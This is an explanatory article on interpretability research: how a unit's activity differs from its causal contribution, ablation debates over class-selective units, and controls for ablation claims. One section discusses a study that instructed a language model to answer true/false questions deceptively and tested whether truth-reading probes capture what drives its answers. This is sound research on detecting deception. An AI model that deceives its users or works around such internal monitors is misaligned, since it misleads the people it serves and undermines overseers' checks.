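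A unit's activation depends on the layers before it, while its effect also depends on how later layers use its output. Neuroscientists call the inputs that drive a unit its receptive field and the effects of its output its projective field. A recording of the unit's activity shows only the receptive field. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit's contribution as the combination of the two fields.

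Suppose an output unit should be on for large things and off for small ones. It has a bias of −2 and receives input from two sigmoid units.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation for a large thing | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| Activation for a small thing | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Outgoing weight | 0.05 | 60 |

| Silenced unit | Output for a large thing | Output for a small thing |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.84 | 0.20 |
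| A | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Unit A's activity perfectly distinguishes large things from small ones, but silencing the unit changes almost nothing because its outgoing weight is close to zero. Unit B barely responds to anything, yet it determines the output because its weight is large.

Training is unlikely to make a unit like A less active. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the unit's effect on the output, and A has almost no effect, so its response can stay much as it is.

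A large outgoing weight doesn't guarantee a large effect either. If a downstream sigmoid unit has a total input of 8, removing a contribution of 3 lowers its output only from 0.9997 to 0.993. Removing the same contribution from a total of 1 would lower the output from 0.73 to 0.12. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the other units contribute at the time.

### Activity and contribution over time

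In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) measured how much a unit's activity can differ from its contribution. They computed Shapley values for a network's output at each moment instead of for one overall performance score. The units' contributions add up to the output at every moment.

The first example is a single artificial neuron that receives 30 sine waves of different frequencies and amplitudes. Each wave's contribution is identical to the wave when the neuron adds them up, and twice the wave when the neuron doubles the sum. In both cases, an input's activity has exactly the same shape as its contribution.

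This stops being true when the neuron passes the sum through tanh, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. With only two inputs, one can work out the contributions by hand:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Contribution of input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tanh(2) = 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −1 | tanh(0) = 0 | 0.76 |

Input 1 has the same value in both rows, but it contributes less when input 2 has already pushed the sum towards the flat part of the curve. Applying tanh to each input separately would give the wrong answer, because two contributions of 0.76 add up to more than the neuron can output.

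Fakhar and colleagues then studied an echo state network, in which 36 tanh units are connected to one another with fixed random weights. Training fits only the weights from these units to the output. The network learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers from its own output, which was fed back to the units.

The correlation between activity and contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and near zero for the rest. The researchers had expected the two to differ, but they had still expected activity to be a good guide to contribution. Three units with very similar activity had quite different contributions. Unit 32 was practically silent for a tanh unit, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but its contribution to the output was large.

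The output weights explain part of this. The unit with the largest weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contributions, and the unit with the smallest weight had the reverse. Fakhar and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds.

The way the network was trained may exaggerate the effect. Its output weights were fitted by least-squares regression, which compensates for a predictor's scale. If a unit's activity were a hundred times smaller, its fitted weight would be a hundred times larger and its direct influence on the output would stay the same. The size of a unit's activity is therefore an especially poor guide to whether this network needs it, and may be a better guide in networks where gradient descent has trained all the weights together.

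Output weights can't explain why some correlations are near zero, because multiplying a signal by a constant doesn't change its shape. Fakhar and colleagues attribute the rest to interactions, since silencing a unit also changes what the other units do. In a chaotic series, small disturbances grow, so a damaged network's output may soon fall out of step with the original. Some of a unit's measured contribution could reflect this drift. But they also found a mismatch in a second network, which produces sine waves of a requested frequency.

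### Contributions in an image classifier

Computing Shapley values for every unit in a large network takes too long, so Melander and colleagues estimate contributions from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies a unit's activation h by the rate at which the output y changes with it:

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h.

This can be misleading when the output responds nonlinearly to the unit. The researchers therefore mostly used Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps as the activations rise from a baseline to their actual values. The resulting contributions add up to the output being explained, which in the main analysis was the score of the network's highest-rated image class.

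One study applied its method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), to ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, using 50,000 images. For each image, it added up the contributions within each channel (a group of units that detect the same pattern in different places). Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer examined, meaning that fewer channels accounted for most of the total, and they became sparser in later layers.

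One measure of sparsity is 0 when all channels have equal values and 1 when only one channel has a nonzero value. Four channels with activations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have a sparsity of 0.02. If the output changes with these channels at rates of 0, 2, 0 and −0.1, multiplying each activation by its rate gives contributions of 0, 1.6, 0 and −0.06, which have a sparsity of 0.96. All four channels are active, but only the second matters much for this output.

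Some increase in sparsity is expected, because a channel needs both an activation and a route to the output to contribute. Explaining only the top class can also miss channels that suppress a rival class, which may be essential to the decision without contributing to the top class's score.

A very active channel in ResNet-50 may be lowering the score of the chosen class. You can't tell this from its activity alone, because the network's activations are never negative, even when a channel's contribution to the score is.

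The evidence from ablation is stronger, because it doesn't rely on the gradient estimates being right. Melander and colleagues trained an autoencoder to describe the contributions as combinations of "modes", which are groups of channels that tend to contribute together. They did the same with activations. For each of the 1,000 image classes, they found the mode most closely associated with it and silenced the channels with the most weight in that mode.

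When channels were chosen by contribution, silencing fewer of them was enough to destroy the network's ability to recognise the class. For black widow spiders, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from two modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. A network that kept only the chosen channels could still recognise the target class.

The two kinds of modes reproduced their data about equally well (average R² of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations), so a poor description of the activations doesn't explain the difference. But the method computes contributions from the score of the class the network chose, so they already include information about that choice. This is the purpose of the method, and it also gives contributions an advantage in finding class-specific channels.

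### The dispute over class-selective units

An earlier debate asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. In the example of large and small things, unit A has a selectivity of 0.90 and unit B, which decides the output, has 0.71.

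Morcos and colleagues silenced units in three image classifiers and measured the rank correlation between each unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, so silencing more selective units tended to do less damage there. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. The researchers concluded that selective units might harm performance, and that studying a network through the inputs that excite single units could be misleading.

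Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy over all classes hides what single units do. They studied AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Silencing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

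The two results are compatible. An average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes adds up to about 73 points, and youth hostels and bedrooms account for 38 of them. More than half of the units in the same layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Removing a selective unit lowered overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it lowered accuracy more on the class that the unit affected most.

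The damage to the worst-hit of 365 classes will always be fairly large, even if the removed unit has no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. To remove a random direction, they mixed the units' outputs through a random rotation, removed one of the mixed signals, and rotated the rest back. Removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class, so picking the worst class doesn't fully explain the damage.

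A unit's activity also partly predicted its role. For about 38% of units, a simple classifier correctly predicted from activity alone which class the unit's removal would damage most. Random guessing would be correct for about 0.3%. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* likewise found that some units matter for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, suspected that redundancy hides a unit's importance when it is ablated alone. They ranked units by how much information their activity gives about the class, then silenced them one by one in that order, keeping each one silent. If informative units matter, removing the least informative ones first should do less damage than removing units at random.

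Across a whole network, removing the units least informative about the class often did more damage than removing the most informative ones. Units in later layers are usually more informative than units in early layers, but also more redundant, so removing the least informative units mostly strips the first layer, on which all the others depend. Within a single layer of ReLU units, however, the more informative units mattered more. Amjad and colleagues recognise this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses across the combined groups.

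In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units from the fourth hidden layer before it stopped supporting classification, yet 100 of those units were enough for full performance. In the third layer, about 70 units were active, and silencing all the others made almost no difference. A unit's inactivity there was good evidence that the network could do without it, but its activity was much weaker evidence that the network needed it.

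For networks of sigmoid units, the link between information and importance was very weak even within a layer. Amjad and colleagues recorded only whether each unit's activation was above or below 0.5. By this measure, a unit like B, whose activation varies only between 0.01 and 0.06, carries no information. But finer divisions gave similar results in their tests, so the threshold probably doesn't fully explain the weak link.

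Measuring information one unit at a time can also miss units that matter only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of an answer that is "yes" only when exactly one of two units is on. This is similar to the earlier pair that worked with both units or neither.

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units during training. Leavitt and Morcos tested this in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) by penalizing or rewarding selectivity as networks trained. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks didn't need to learn selectivity for classes, and that learning it sometimes impaired them. Selectivity may still be useful temporarily, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found it important for learning in the early epochs (passes through the training data).

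### Information that a probe can read

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from the activations, but that doesn't mean the network uses it. In the earlier example, a probe could read size perfectly from unit A.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave it factual statements to label "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer deceptively. A probe on the model's 20th layer separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. The probe's reading is w·h, the sum of the layer's activations h, each multiplied by its weight in w.

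To find out what the probe relies on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction d is called a feature, and its own activation f is the amount of that direction in the sum. The probe's reading is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by |w·d|, which measures how closely a feature's direction agrees with the probe, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

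They then subtracted sets of 16 features from the model's activations and counted how often its answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| high activation and alignment with the probe | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

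Removing the features best aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading more than removing the features high in both rankings, but changed the answer only half as often. It also removed more of the activations' overall size, 13.9% compared with 5.7%, so the amount removed can't explain why it changed fewer answers.

The abstract compares "up to 27%" for the shared features with 6% for features that only the probe ranks highly, but the 27% comes from removing 54 features. The contrast was smaller with 28 features per set and statements kept out of the ranking, at 12.2% and 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for random features. Features that matter mainly to the probe therefore still had some influence on the answer.

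The title also overstates the results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so that direction does affect the model. The set with the strongest effect in the table also came from the probe, after the researchers accounted for how active each feature is. Judging a feature by its alignment alone is a mistake because it ignores f in the formula. A gradient has the same weakness, because it measures what would happen if the feature changed, whether or not the feature is active.

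In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and the model didn't become more honest. Removing 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, the most at any point, but removing all 126 changed only 10%, because some of the later features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. These results come from one layer of one model.

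### Controls for a claim of relevance

The random features in this study are a weak control. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, so removing 16 random ones subtracts almost nothing. A fair control has to subtract about as much as the ablation being tested.

Silencing any group of units may do some damage, so the basic control is a set of random masks that silence the same number of units in each layer as the chosen mask. Matching by layer matters because some layers are more sensitive than others. With 20 random masks, the chance that the chosen mask does more damage than all of them by luck is 1 in 21.

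The control units should also be about as active as the tested units, because zeroing a more active unit removes more activation. A control chosen this way is called activity-matched.

These comparisons are unusually easy in the ISC model because Nam and colleagues scored every mask. One could compare a group of six task units with all 134,595 other groups of six, or only with those that have about the same total activation.

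Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, used both kinds of control in models that take speech as well as text. The models classified speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired based on their descriptions of a picture, given as speech, transcript or both. The researchers tested eight models and kept the five that did the task well enough with at least one of these forms of input, which left 12 combinations of model and input.

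For each combination, they recorded how often each neuron was active for healthy and for impaired speakers. One mask silenced neurons that were more often active for healthy speakers, and another silenced those more often active for impaired speakers. Each mask covered the 0.5% of neurons with the largest differences. If a group of neurons supports the answer "healthy", silencing it should move answers towards "impaired".

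Each of the 24 masks was compared with 20 random control masks that had the same number of units in each layer. Only seven had a significantly larger effect than their controls. The other 17 may have had effects too small for the test to detect, but a large difference in activity between the two classes was not enough to establish relevance.

Four masks had especially large effects. One changed 88% of a model's correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", while its random controls changed 16% on average. A study without controls might have reported even a 16% effect as a finding.

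Zhao and colleagues then took the eight masks with the largest effects and compared each with 20 sets of neurons from the same layers, matched to the chosen neurons in how often and how strongly they were active. Six of the eight masks, including the four strongest, still had significantly more effect than their matched sets, so differences in overall activity can't easily explain those six results.

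The researchers also checked whether the masks disrupted an unrelated judgment, the speaker's gender. The four strongest masks left the models' answers unchanged, while masks chosen for gender strongly affected those answers.

Even these neurons don't seem to be what the models use to tell healthy speakers from impaired ones. Silencing them shifted nearly all the answers in the same direction, which had much the same effect as moving the cut-off for calling a speaker impaired. A single constant shift accounted for 61% to 91% of the change. The models still ranked the speakers in much the same order. Zhao and colleagues measured the ranking by the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random impaired speaker as more likely to be impaired than a random healthy one. The AUC fell by at most 0.06 for the four masks.

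Many more neurons carried information about impairment than influenced the answer. Probes trained on the chosen neurons reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But probes trained on the same number of random neurons, or on all the neurons, did about as well. A classifier that used only the words in the transcripts reached 0.91. The chosen neurons had an advantage only when the probe could use very few neurons, and that advantage wasn't statistically reliable.

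One can read impairment from random neurons whose removal hardly changes the answer, but the models may still use this information. If they use it redundantly, removing a random 0.5% of the neurons would have little effect because the other 99.5% carry the same information. Testing this would require removing the information from all the neurons at once, as Oskin did by removing a whole direction from a layer's output.
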